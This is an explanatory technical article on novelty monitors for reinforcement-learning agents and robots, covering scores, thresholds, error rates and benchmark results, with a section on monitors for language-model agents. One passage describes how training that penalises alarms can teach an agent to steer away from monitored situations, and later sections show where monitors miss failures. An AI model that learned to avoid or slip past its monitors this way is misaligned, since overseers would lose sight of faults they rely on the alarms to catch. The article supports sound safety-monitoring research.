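# Novelty monitors for agents that choose what they observe

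## Agents, reference data and alarms

A novelty monitor is a program that raises an alarm when a system receives inputs unlike those it met in training and testing. Learned systems need this warning because they tend to fail without any sign that something is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Most work on novelty monitors concerns classifiers like this one, which sort images or texts into categories and have no influence over which inputs they receive. An agent is a system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, and its actions partly determine its later inputs. This changes what an alarm is evidence of and complicates the usual ways of counting a monitor's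 mistakes.

### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a loading dock to a packing station through either a north or a south corridor. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how heavy its load is and whether the floor is wet. The robot has no direct access to the state. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and wheel readings, and different states can produce the same observation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which one image of a door could come from many places. The robot would have the same problem if its two corridors looked identical.

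An *action* is what the robot does at one step, such as "turn north" or "drive on". A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its next action from what it has observed. The choice may be random, so a policy is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions on one trip. Most of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. It adds a reward, a number that scores each step, and searches for a policy that maximizes the total reward.

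When the observation reveals the state, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ splits into factors, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $d_0$ gives the chance of each starting state and $T$ gives the chance of each next state after a given action. The robot's designers control $\pi$, while the warehouse, including its floors and forklifts, determines $T$. A change in $\pi$ or $T$ alters which trajectories are likely, and we cannot always tell from a log of trajectories which one changed.

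### How often a policy goes where

The *visitation distribution* $d^\pi(s,a)$ records how often a given policy, in a given environment, reaches each state and takes each action there. For trips of $H$ steps it is an average over the steps:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Each trip has two steps. At the dock, the robot picks a corridor, then it drives through that corridor and always arrives. The robot turns north on 90% of trips under Policy A and on 20% under Policy B.

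| State and action | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| At the dock, turn north | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| At the dock, turn south | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| In the north corridor, drive on | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| In the south corridor, drive on | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Each column sums to 1. The warehouse is the same in both columns, but the robot's camera records eight times as much of the south corridor under Policy B.

Many papers use a discounted version, which gives early steps more weight. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the total 1. Discounting usually has a mild effect. In a machine-replacement problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a machine that starts in good condition spends 66.7% of its time in that condition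 in the long run, and discounting raises the figure to 69.0%. The plain average seems more natural for a monitor, since a hazard at the end of a trip matters as much as one at the start.

### Reference data, scores and thresholds

Suppose the engineers log 1,000 trips under Policy A, about 900 going north and 100 going south. This log is the *reference data*, the recorded experience that defines what counts as familiar. A state or action is *out-of-distribution* if it has low or zero probability under the distribution that produced the log.

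A *novelty score* is a number that rises as a state, transition or trajectory looks less like the reference data. One crude score is the negative logarithm of a pair's share of the log. Driving through the north corridor scores $-\ln 0.45 \approx 0.8$, and driving through the south corridor scores $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. A side aisle that never appears in the log scores infinity, though working versions cap the score. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a *threshold*. With a threshold of 4, the robot sets off the alarm only in the aisle. With a threshold of 2, it also sets off the alarm on every trip through the south corridor.

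A novelty monitor consists of the score, the threshold and a response. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) mentions two possible responses, parking a self-driving car at the roadside and triggering a security escalation in a computer network. The warehouse robot might stop and call a technician.

Researchers use the terms for such monitors inconsistently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish that task from anomaly detection, novelty detection and several other related tasks, partly by whether the training data have category labels. Reinforcement learning data have no such labels, and Nasvytis and colleagues report that researchers in that field often use "out-of-distribution detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably.

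### How a monitor can be wrong

A *false alarm* is an alarm in a normal case, and a *missed detection* is the absence of an alarm in an abnormal one. For a score $S$ and threshold $\delta$, the false-alarm rate is $\Pr(S > \delta \mid \text{normal})$ and the detection rate is $\Pr(S > \delta \mid \text{abnormal})$. The remaining abnormal cases are missed detections. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), missed detections may let hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

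These definitions don't specify what "normal" means, and the literature defines it in more than one way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, calls a case normal if it comes from the familiar distribution. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots, counts an alarm as false if the robot goes on to complete its task. If the warehouse robot sets off an alarm in an unfamiliar but harmless side aisle and then delivers its parcel, the alarm is a correct detection by the survey's definition but a false alarm by the robot paper's. Two error rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of normal.

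*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for agents' monitors, treats a monitor's output as a sequence of scores, one per step. The alarm sounds at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold, and *detection delay* is the time from the onset of a change to that first alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms with a stream of random numbers whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th sample. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the shift is far too small to see by eye. A running statistic with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 samples after it happens. Lowering the threshold to 1 would detect it much sooner, but would also cause a false alarm at sample 112.

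There is a limit to how far cleverness can improve this trade. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate, the best achievable average delay is, for small $\alpha$, roughly

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution after the change, $f_1$, differs from the one before it, $f_0$. For bell-curve noise of unit variance, $D$ is half the square of the shift. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay, whereas making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed amount, about 460 samples in the example above. In its basic form the result is for independent draws from one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. A robot's observations do not come like that.

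Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one, with half credit for ties. If normal cases score 1, 2 and 4 and abnormal cases score 3 and 5, the abnormal case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A score that carries no information gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated an input as more abnormal when the classifier's highest category probability was lower. The AUROC was 95% for telling photographs of scenes from the small object images that one classifier had trained on. It was only 61% for telling weblog text from the newswire that a grammatical tagger had trained on, because the two kinds of text were too similar.

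A monitor with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless as an alarm, because AUROC does not depend on how rare abnormal cases are. Suppose 10 trips in 10,000 are abnormal, and a monitor catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flags about 500 normal trips, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms are real.

The choice of normal cases can also make a detector for agents look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander, with nine kinds of fault that each began a third of the way into the flight. One detector, which tracks how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, initially had a high AUROC because its scores differed between the early and late parts of a flight even when there was no fault. When the researchers compared faulty flights with fault-free flights at the same time steps, its AUROC fell to 54%, close to guessing.

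### Inputs from outside and inputs the agent helps to make

When the robot turns south at the dock, its next camera image shows the south corridor because it turned south. By contrast, a classifier that misreads an address label at the packing station doesn't change which parcel comes next on the belt, as long as nobody uses its outputs to steer the belt. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that when later observations depend on earlier actions, as the robot's do, this breaks the common assumption that data points are independent draws from a single distribution.

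The dependence affects even how researchers test a monitor. Mittag and colleagues could imitate five of their nine faults, such as a noisy sensor, by editing recordings of normal flights. The other four, including a stuck engine control, needed live flights. A stuck control carries the lander into new states, where the policy takes new actions that lead to further new states. Editing a recording can't reproduce this because the recorded lander stays on its original path.

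Alarms can become more frequent because the robot's policy has changed or because its surroundings have. With the threshold at 2 and the log from Policy A as reference data, the alarm sounds on 10% of trips while the robot follows Policy A. If a manager installs Policy B, it sounds on 80%. Pallets across the north corridor could cause a similar rise by forcing the robot south, and the manager could not tell from the number of alarms whether the new software or the pallets were responsible.

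A monitor can detect only changes that affect the agent's observations. If a robot always goes north, oil on the floor of the south corridor does not affect what it observes. Even a monitor that works perfectly will raise no alarm about the oil as long as the robot avoids that corridor.

Training can also teach the agent to avoid alarms. If each alarm reduces the robot's reward during training, a policy that always goes north earns more than one that sometimes goes south, even on days when the north corridor is full of forklifts. This can happen without the robot representing the monitor or "wanting" to defeat it, because training favours whichever policy collects the most reward.

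### Learning from a record and learning without disaster

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed record of past experience. As Levine and colleagues describe it, an earlier policy, possibly unknown, collects the data once. The new policy then trains without any contact with the environment and acts for the first time after training ends. This suits settings such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The main difficulty, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), is that the learned policy may meet state-action pairs that are "poorly represented in the fixed dataset". Such a dataset has poor *coverage*, which is the extent to which the reference data include the states and actions a policy will visit. The log of 1,000 trips covers Policy A well and Policy B thinly, and it does not cover any policy that uses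 the side aisle.

*Safe exploration* means learning by trial without making an irreparable mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes the danger to taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. The robot can learn that the south corridor is slow by trying it, but it cannot usefully learn about an open lift shaft that way. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance, which may be poor during learning, from safety, which must hold in every episode. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes two ways to make this precise. One imposes a constraint separate from the reward, such as a cap on expected damage. The other puts everything into the reward and treats a catastrophe as an unboundedly bad outcome or a trap state that the agent cannot leave. In both cases, if one of two untried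 actions is wonderful, the other is ruinous, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the agent can only guess. It needs some further assumption from outside, such as a safety rule it has from the start, a mentor it can ask, or a fallback action that is always safe.

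## Unfamiliar states, unfamiliar transitions and dangerous situations

An engineer may install a novelty monitor to detect a rare state, a changed transition, an odd trajectory made of ordinary steps, or a situation that the policy handles badly. The warehouse robot can encounter any one of these without the other three, though they often occur together and are therefore easy to confuse.

Suppose the robot takes a side aisle that never appears in its log. Its wheels respond as usual, the trip proceeds in the usual order and the parcel arrives. Only a monitor that scores states will raise an alarm.

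Now suppose the robot slips ten centimetres to the left on a patch of oil in the north corridor, then corrects its course within a second and delivers the parcel. The slip takes it to a spot where it has been many times, but "drive on" does not normally lead there. To detect the oil, a monitor has to compare the robot's new state with the one its action usually produces.

On another day the robot drives to the end of the north corridor and back three times before delivering the parcel on time. The log contains many U-turns, because the robot makes way for forklifts. Every state and transition in the trip is familiar, but the trip as a whole is odd.

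Finally, the robot may scrape the same fire door on every trip. The log then contains many such scrapes, so the state, the transition and the trip are all familiar. Any novelty score will be low, so someone has to inspect the door to find the problem.

Researchers classify unfamiliar situations in several ways. Nasvytis and colleagues separate *sensory* anomalies, such as dust on a lens, which change what the agent observes but not how the world works, from *semantic* anomalies, such as altered gravity, which change how the world responds to actions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates *state-based* cases, in which the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, from *environment-based* cases, in which the transition probabilities have changed. Neither scheme has a category for the scraped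 fire door.

### How the scores work

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation lies from the average of the reference data, allowing for the way the measurements vary together. If $x$ is the list of current measurements, $\mu$ is their average in the reference data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each one varies and how they move together, the score is

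$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose heavier parcels make the robot's motor draw more current, with a correlation of 0.9. If a parcel is two standard deviations heavier than average and the current is two standard deviations above average, the score is about 4. If the current is instead two standard deviations below average, the score is 80, although each reading is still two standard deviations from its average.

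The formula assumes that the reference data form a single oval cloud. If half the robot's trips go through each corridor, its average position is inside the wall between them, and a robot embedded in that wall would score zero. A *kernel density estimate* avoids this by placing a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ recorded points and adding up the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z = -\log(\hat p(x)+\epsilon),$$

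where $d$ is the number of measurements and $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The price is a large appetite for data. The simulated moon lander that Mittag and colleagues used reports six continuous measurements and two leg-contact signals. Dividing each continuous measurement into ten bands gives a million cells, and the researchers fitted their detectors to at most 15,000 recorded steps.

When these two scores use only the current state, they ignore the action and its result. A *dynamics residual* is the gap between the next state that a model predicted and the one that occurred. The best-known version for agents is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. It trains several networks on the reference data, draws several predictions $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ from each network $m$, and keeps the smallest error:

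$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\ \big\| s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \big\|^2 .$$

Taking the minimum makes the score lenient. In a naturally noisy world, a transition counts as normal if any one of the predictions comes close.

*Ensemble disagreement* uses the same kind of networks differently. It is the spread of their $M$ predictions around their average $\bar s_{t+1}$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\|^2 .$$

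Networks trained on the same data tend to disagree more where the data were sparse. Their disagreement is therefore a sign of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. An agent can compute this disagreement before it acts, because the calculation doesn't require the actual next state. Some training methods use it as a penalty.

The residual can be positive when the disagreement is zero, and vice versa. Suppose all five networks predict that the robot will advance 1 metre on the oily patch, but it advances only 0.8. The disagreement is zero and the residual is 0.04, so a monitor that uses only disagreement can miss a change in a well-known place. In the side aisle, the networks might predict 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. If the robot advances exactly 1 metre, the disagreement is 0.08 and the residual is zero.

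*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a way of adding up small deviations over time. It takes some number $e_t$, such as a dynamics residual, subtracts its normal average $\nu$ and a small allowance $k$, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Suppose the normal average is 1.0 and the allowance is 0.1. If a worn bearing raises the average to 1.3, the total grows by about 0.2 per step and reaches a threshold of 2 after about ten steps, even though no single reading of 1.3 would have looked suspicious. A single spike of 2.5 adds only 1.4 to the total, which then falls by 0.1 per step if readings return to normal.

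### Nine faults on a moon lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite from Mittag and colleagues, compares these five scores with three others. One comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation, rebuilds it and uses the error as its score. Another summarizes recent readings by statistics such as their average and slope. The last is the detector of diverging trajectories whose early success came from timing. The researchers fitted all eight to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC, calculated by comparing faulty and normal flights at the same time steps. The delay is the average number of steps until that detector's alarm, out of a possible 334.

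| Fault | How introduced | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Edited recording | Time-series statistics | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Edited recording | Time-series statistics | 99.8% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited recording | Time-series statistics | 99.9% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Edited recording | Density estimate | 99.7% | 0.0 |
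| Readings that arrive late | Edited recording | PEDM | 69.7% | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine control | Live flight | Density estimate | 91.9% | 45.3 |
| Every movement magnified | Live flight | PEDM | 92.7% | 297.3 |
| Movement magnified only under main engine | Live flight | PEDM | 63.6% | 334.0 |
| Magnification that grows slowly | Live flight | PEDM | 86.9% | 326.1 |

All the near-perfect results come from recordings that the researchers edited after the flight. The four live faults change the lander's path as it flies. To magnify a movement, the simulator multiplies each change of state and writes the result back before the policy's next decision.

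Even the edited recordings are simplified, because the policy acted on clean readings and only the record is noisy. This is realistic for a bad link between the lander and its monitor, but a lander with a noisy sensor would act on the noise and end up somewhere else.

When the lander's readings arrive late, the trajectory is odd even though each reading looks normal by itself, because each is a true state from up to ten steps earlier. PEDM detects this best because a stale reading does not fit the action the policy is taking, but it still took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm.

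The stuck control shows that an alarm may reveal little about its cause. The density estimate did well because the jammed engine pushed the lander into strange positions. PEDM received the action the policy had commanded rather than the one the engine carried out, and neither detector compared the two.

A detector can also rank faulty steps above normal ones and still raise its alarm late. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 87%, and the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score among held-out normal transitions, and most abnormal scores stayed below it. For magnified movements, the time-series statistics had an AUROC of 90% and an average delay of 27 steps, so an operator might well prefer them. CUSUM, the standard method for detecting slow drift, had an average AUROC of 49.5%, about the same as guessing. It adds up deviations in the number it tracks, so it can't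 detect a fault that doesn't change that number.

PEDM detected a large fault much better than a small one. Its AUROC was 93% at the setting in the table, where each movement of the lander was 2.2 times what it should have been, but only 61% when the researchers magnified movements by 15%.

### Errors that resemble each other

Nasvytis and colleagues had already found in 2024 that one-step predictions can miss faults that persist. A smudge on a lens, for example, distorts every image in a similar way, but most earlier tests added independent random noise at each step. The researchers imitated the smudge with noise of the form $Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, in which each error is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous error plus new random noise $\varepsilon_t$. Each episode began with independent noise, which they switched to correlated noise at a random time. They aimed to keep the noise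 equally strong so that only its pattern would change.

Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics from the last ten values of each measurement and passes them to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats a point as odd if only a few splits separate it from the rest. In a test where the observation was only noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 89% when each error resembled the previous one and 83% when it resembled the one two steps back, compared with 51% and 50% for PEDM.

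The order reversed for severe physical faults. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM scored between 90% and 100% on five such faults, including a strong extra force, while DEXTER scored between 55% and 71%. When the researchers added a CUSUM rule to both, PEDM raised its alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER took 50 steps or more. A sudden, large change is obvious in a single transition, and averaging it over a ten-step window makes it harder to detect.

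A year later, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of DEXTER was necessary. DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each measurement. DEEDEE uses two: the average of the last ten values and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the other nine. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, and had the higher AUROC in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise. On five severe faults in a simulated reaching arm, however, DEEDEE scored between 65% and 72%, while PEDM scored at least 95% on four of them.

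Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why DEEDEE succeeds even though neither of its numbers measures correlation. The average probably explains most of this success, because ten independent errors largely cancel out, whereas ten similar errors push the average to one side. If so, DEEDEE detects a lasting offset rather than correlation itself, and it might miss correlated errors that alternate in sign.

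### What a guarantee of detection covers

Prashant and colleagues offer a guaranteed detection rate, which the other detectors lack. They train five networks to compress and rebuild the agent's next state, given its previous state. A network rebuilds common transitions well and rare ones badly, so its error serves as a novelty score. The researchers then run the agent in its training environment and collect the errors. For a chosen $\delta$, they set the threshold so that a fraction $\delta$ of these errors fall below it. The alarm sounds if all five networks' errors exceed the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

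With $\delta$ at 5%, however, 95% of *normal* errors also lie above the threshold. The sorted list contains only normal transitions, so it alone gives no information about the errors of abnormal ones. The guarantee also needs the assumption that abnormal transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. This is plausible, but it is what a detector is supposed to establish. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and it uses five networks to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five to exceed the threshold also makes detection harder. If each network exceeds it on 95% of abnormal transitions, all five might exceed it together on as few as 75%.

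The method ranks transitions fairly well. Its overall AUROC was between 76% and 88% across four simulated tasks, higher in each than the four methods it was compared with. This comparison does not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

The networks also receive the previous state but not the action. If the warehouse robot started turning south at the dock where it used to turn north, the next state would be unexpected and the detector might raise an alarm, even though the warehouse had not changed. PEDM does receive the action, so it can classify the turn as normal if the log contains enough turns to the south.

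### Alarms that come in time

Even a perfect detector of change might not prevent any harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Can you trust your Agent?* using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. In its training environment the arm succeeded 99 times out of 100 and never dropped the box dangerously, which they defined as onto the floor or from more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They then changed the task in five ways and recorded 100 episodes of each.

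Detectors are usually judged by whether they can tell steps in a changed environment from steps in the original one. On this test, a detector based on the nearest recorded state, a network that predicted several steps ahead, and PEDM each had an average AUROC of about 90%.

In a stricter test, an alarm counted as a detection only if it came early enough for freezing the arm to prevent the dangerous drop. To find how early that was, the researchers replayed each episode that contained such a drop and froze the arm one step before it, then two, and so on, until freezing prevented it. Freezing could prevent 151 of the 198 drops, but on average it had to begin 10 to 20 steps ahead, depending on the change. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 99% of normal steps stayed below it. The table gives the results for PEDM, the best of the three.

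| Change | Failed episodes | Dangerous drops | Detected in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 86 | 52 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 18 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere in place of the box | 44 | 36 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 11 | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 56 | 68 | 29% | 100% |

On average, PEDM detected 65% of the dangerous cases in time, with a false-alarm rate of 81%. The other two detected 52% and 55%, with false-alarm rates of about 85%. Detection could therefore have made this arm safer, but it would also have stopped the arm in most of the episodes where nothing dangerous was about to happen. The gain also depends on the fallback. When the box moved by itself, freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, however early the alarm came.

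Novelty was evidence of danger, since dangerous drops rose from none in 100 familiar episodes to 198 in 500 unfamiliar ones. But it was weak evidence about any single episode, because the arm completed its task in 285 of those 500. Even a box 20 times as heavy, which is extremely unfamiliar, was delivered 82 times out of 100. Haider and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind are sensitive but not specific, and that whether an unknown state is hazardous depends on the task.

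The way some benchmarks are built hides this problem. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the gravity, masses and lengths in simple simulated tasks, then kept only the versions in which the trained policy failed. Their test therefore contains no harmless changes, so a detector that would raise an alarm at every harmless change would not score any worse for it.

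### Familiar failures

Treating familiar episodes as safe worked well for the simulated arm, which failed once in 100 of them. But that arm had mastered its training environment. Familiarity indicates safety only to the extent that the behaviour recorded in the reference data was safe.

*EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that monitor their own competence, reports that robots in real rooms often fail even under normal conditions because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors build up. It therefore labels each run by whether the task succeeded. It also warns that ordinary novelty detectors prompt people to take over from robots that are handling an unfamiliar scene well.

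Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measured how useful novelty is on its own. They tested two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. One of their scores is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal features from the reference data. The other doesn't use the reference data. The robot carries out only the first part of each planned sequence before planning again, and this score measures how much the new plan contradicts the unused part of the old one.

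The researchers judged both scores by the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, against recall, the share of failures that the monitor catches. On a large set of simulated tasks, the novelty score averaged 0.87 for one model and 0.64 for the other, while the consistency score averaged 0.96 and 0.75. On these tasks, inconsistency in the policy therefore predicted failure better than novelty in the scene did. However, the novelty score often gave earlier warnings, and it did better when a robot kept repeating the same failed movement.

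Both scores can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction without moving erratically, because it may still produce familiar features and consistent plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same weakness in consistency checks, since a robot can stall while its policy produces constant outputs. Its monitor, Sentinel, adds a separate check that uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. That check needs a description of the task, because no amount of data about what is usual specifies what the robot is supposed to achieve.

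Several recent monitors try to make novelty a better predictor of failure by using only successful runs as reference data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this with random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network on familiar observations and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The paper combines a series of unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next action. Reinforcement learning researchers first proposed the distillation score to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar states, whereas here a high score is a reason to stop.

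Successful runs are also used to set the threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest of those. A further successful run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate may not hold for runs of a different kind. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) set thresholds in a similar way and then started real robots from unfamiliar positions. Most of the methods it tested marked most runs as failures, and in some cases they passed almost none of the successful ones. The paper adds that these successes were often slow and jerky, so a strict judge might have called some of them failures too.

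### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent acts by writing commands and calling software tools, and its trajectory is a list of these steps. Novelty in these trajectories typically comes from an unusual sequence of ordinary steps. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's phone account. After checking roaming charges and upgrading a handset, the agent searches for new applications to download, a step that would be unremarkable in another task.

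Advani first converted each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists over the trajectory and applied standard outlier detectors. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.53 and 0.69. The test set had 836 anomalous trajectories and 1,000 good ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 0.63. Averaging had obscured unusual steps. A network that processed the steps in order, and also checked whether the plan matched the task, scored 0.88 on one collection of trajectories and 0.94 on the other. *TrajAD* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose models struggle to detect anomalous trajectories, and trained a specialized model that did better.

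It is less clear that these systems distinguish the unusual from the wrong. In Advani's test, a language model created the anomalies by inserting steps that were wrong for the task, so again every anomaly was also an error. The network caught 92% and 86% of the trajectories in two further collections, but these contained only failures and attacks, so no false-alarm rate can be calculated. Its precision fell on trajectories of more than ten steps because it reconstructed long but valid plans poorly, and so raised false alarms about plans that were merely unlike most of the training data.

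A monitor may also have little information about the agent. *TraceAegis* (2025) labels an agent's run as normal or abnormal from its tool calls alone, because a company may not be able to get the agent's prompts or internal reasoning. Two agents with different purposes could make the same tool calls, and this kind of monitor could not distinguish them.

### Policies that do not respond

In all the quantitative tests above, the policy stayed fixed while the researchers varied the world or the detector. Mittag and colleagues used one trained lander for every flight, and Haider and colleagues froze their arm's policy before the first change. Nasvytis and colleagues trained a separate policy for each level of noise but did not let it adapt to the alarms, and Aljaafari and colleagues did the same. Prashant and colleagues ended an episode when the alarm sounded, which shortened that episode but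 did not change how the agent behaved in the next one. Advani scored stored trajectories.

A fixed policy makes the comparison between detectors fair, since they all score the same behaviour. But each detection rate then applies to the distribution of states visited by a policy developed without the monitor. A lander that had learned to avoid alarms would visit other states, and the faults in its flights could be much harder or easier to detect than those in the table.

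## Shifts the agent causes and shifts in the world

Apart from the chance of the starting state, a trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and transition terms $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, so changes in the robot's behaviour and changes in the warehouse enter it separately. Let the subscript 0 mark the time when the engineers recorded the reference data, and 1 the present. If the starting states have not changed, then

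$$\log\frac{p_1(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \log\frac{T_1(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{T_0(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

A *self-induced shift* is a change in an agent's observations caused by its own behaviour. In the simplest case, the policy terms change and the transition terms do not, so the second sum is zero. An *environment shift* is a change in how the world responds to the same action in the same state, and it appears in the second sum. The definitions overlap when the agent's behaviour changes the world, as when a robot wears out the floor it drives on.

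Not every change fits these two terms. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five possible sources: the starting state, the way states produce observations (which a dirty lens alters), the implementation of the policy, the transitions and the reward. They also use "distributional shift" more narrowly than many other researchers. When the robot visits other places because ordinary learning has changed its policy, they call this a consequence of learning rather than a shift, but they do count it as a shift when the same policy picks different actions because engineers run it at lower numerical precision. A monitor that scores states may respond to both changes in the same way.

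### Two monitors in two corridors

In a new version of the warehouse, the reference policy takes the south corridor on 5% of trips and the new policy takes it on 60%. The building is unchanged. One monitor records only which corridor the robot enters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05} + 0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 1.49 - 0.35 \approx 1.145$$

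nats per trip, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This is a large shift. By the formula $|\log\alpha|/D$ for the best achievable delay, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand could detect it after about six trips.

A second monitor compares the outcome of each action with the true transition probabilities. The new policy has not changed these probabilities, so the monitor measures a divergence of exactly zero, no matter how often the robot turns south.

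Now someone spills oil in the north corridor. The robot skids on 30% of its trips through that corridor, up from 2% when the floor was dry. Each trip north provides $0.30\ln(0.30/0.02) + 0.70\ln(0.70/0.98) \approx 0.58$ nats of evidence that the floor has changed. The table gives the divergence in nats per trip, averaged over both corridors.

| Situation | Monitor of corridors | Monitor of transitions |
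|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, dry floor | 0 | 0 |
| New policy, dry floor | 1.145 | 0 |
| Reference policy, oil in the north corridor | 0 | 0.55 |
| New policy, oil in the north corridor | 1.145 | 0.23 |

The oil is equally slippery in the last two rows, but the new policy drives over it less than half as often. The transition monitor's shortest achievable detection delay therefore rises from about 13 trips to about 30. A change of policy causes no false alarm in this monitor, but it affects how quickly the monitor can detect a change in the world.

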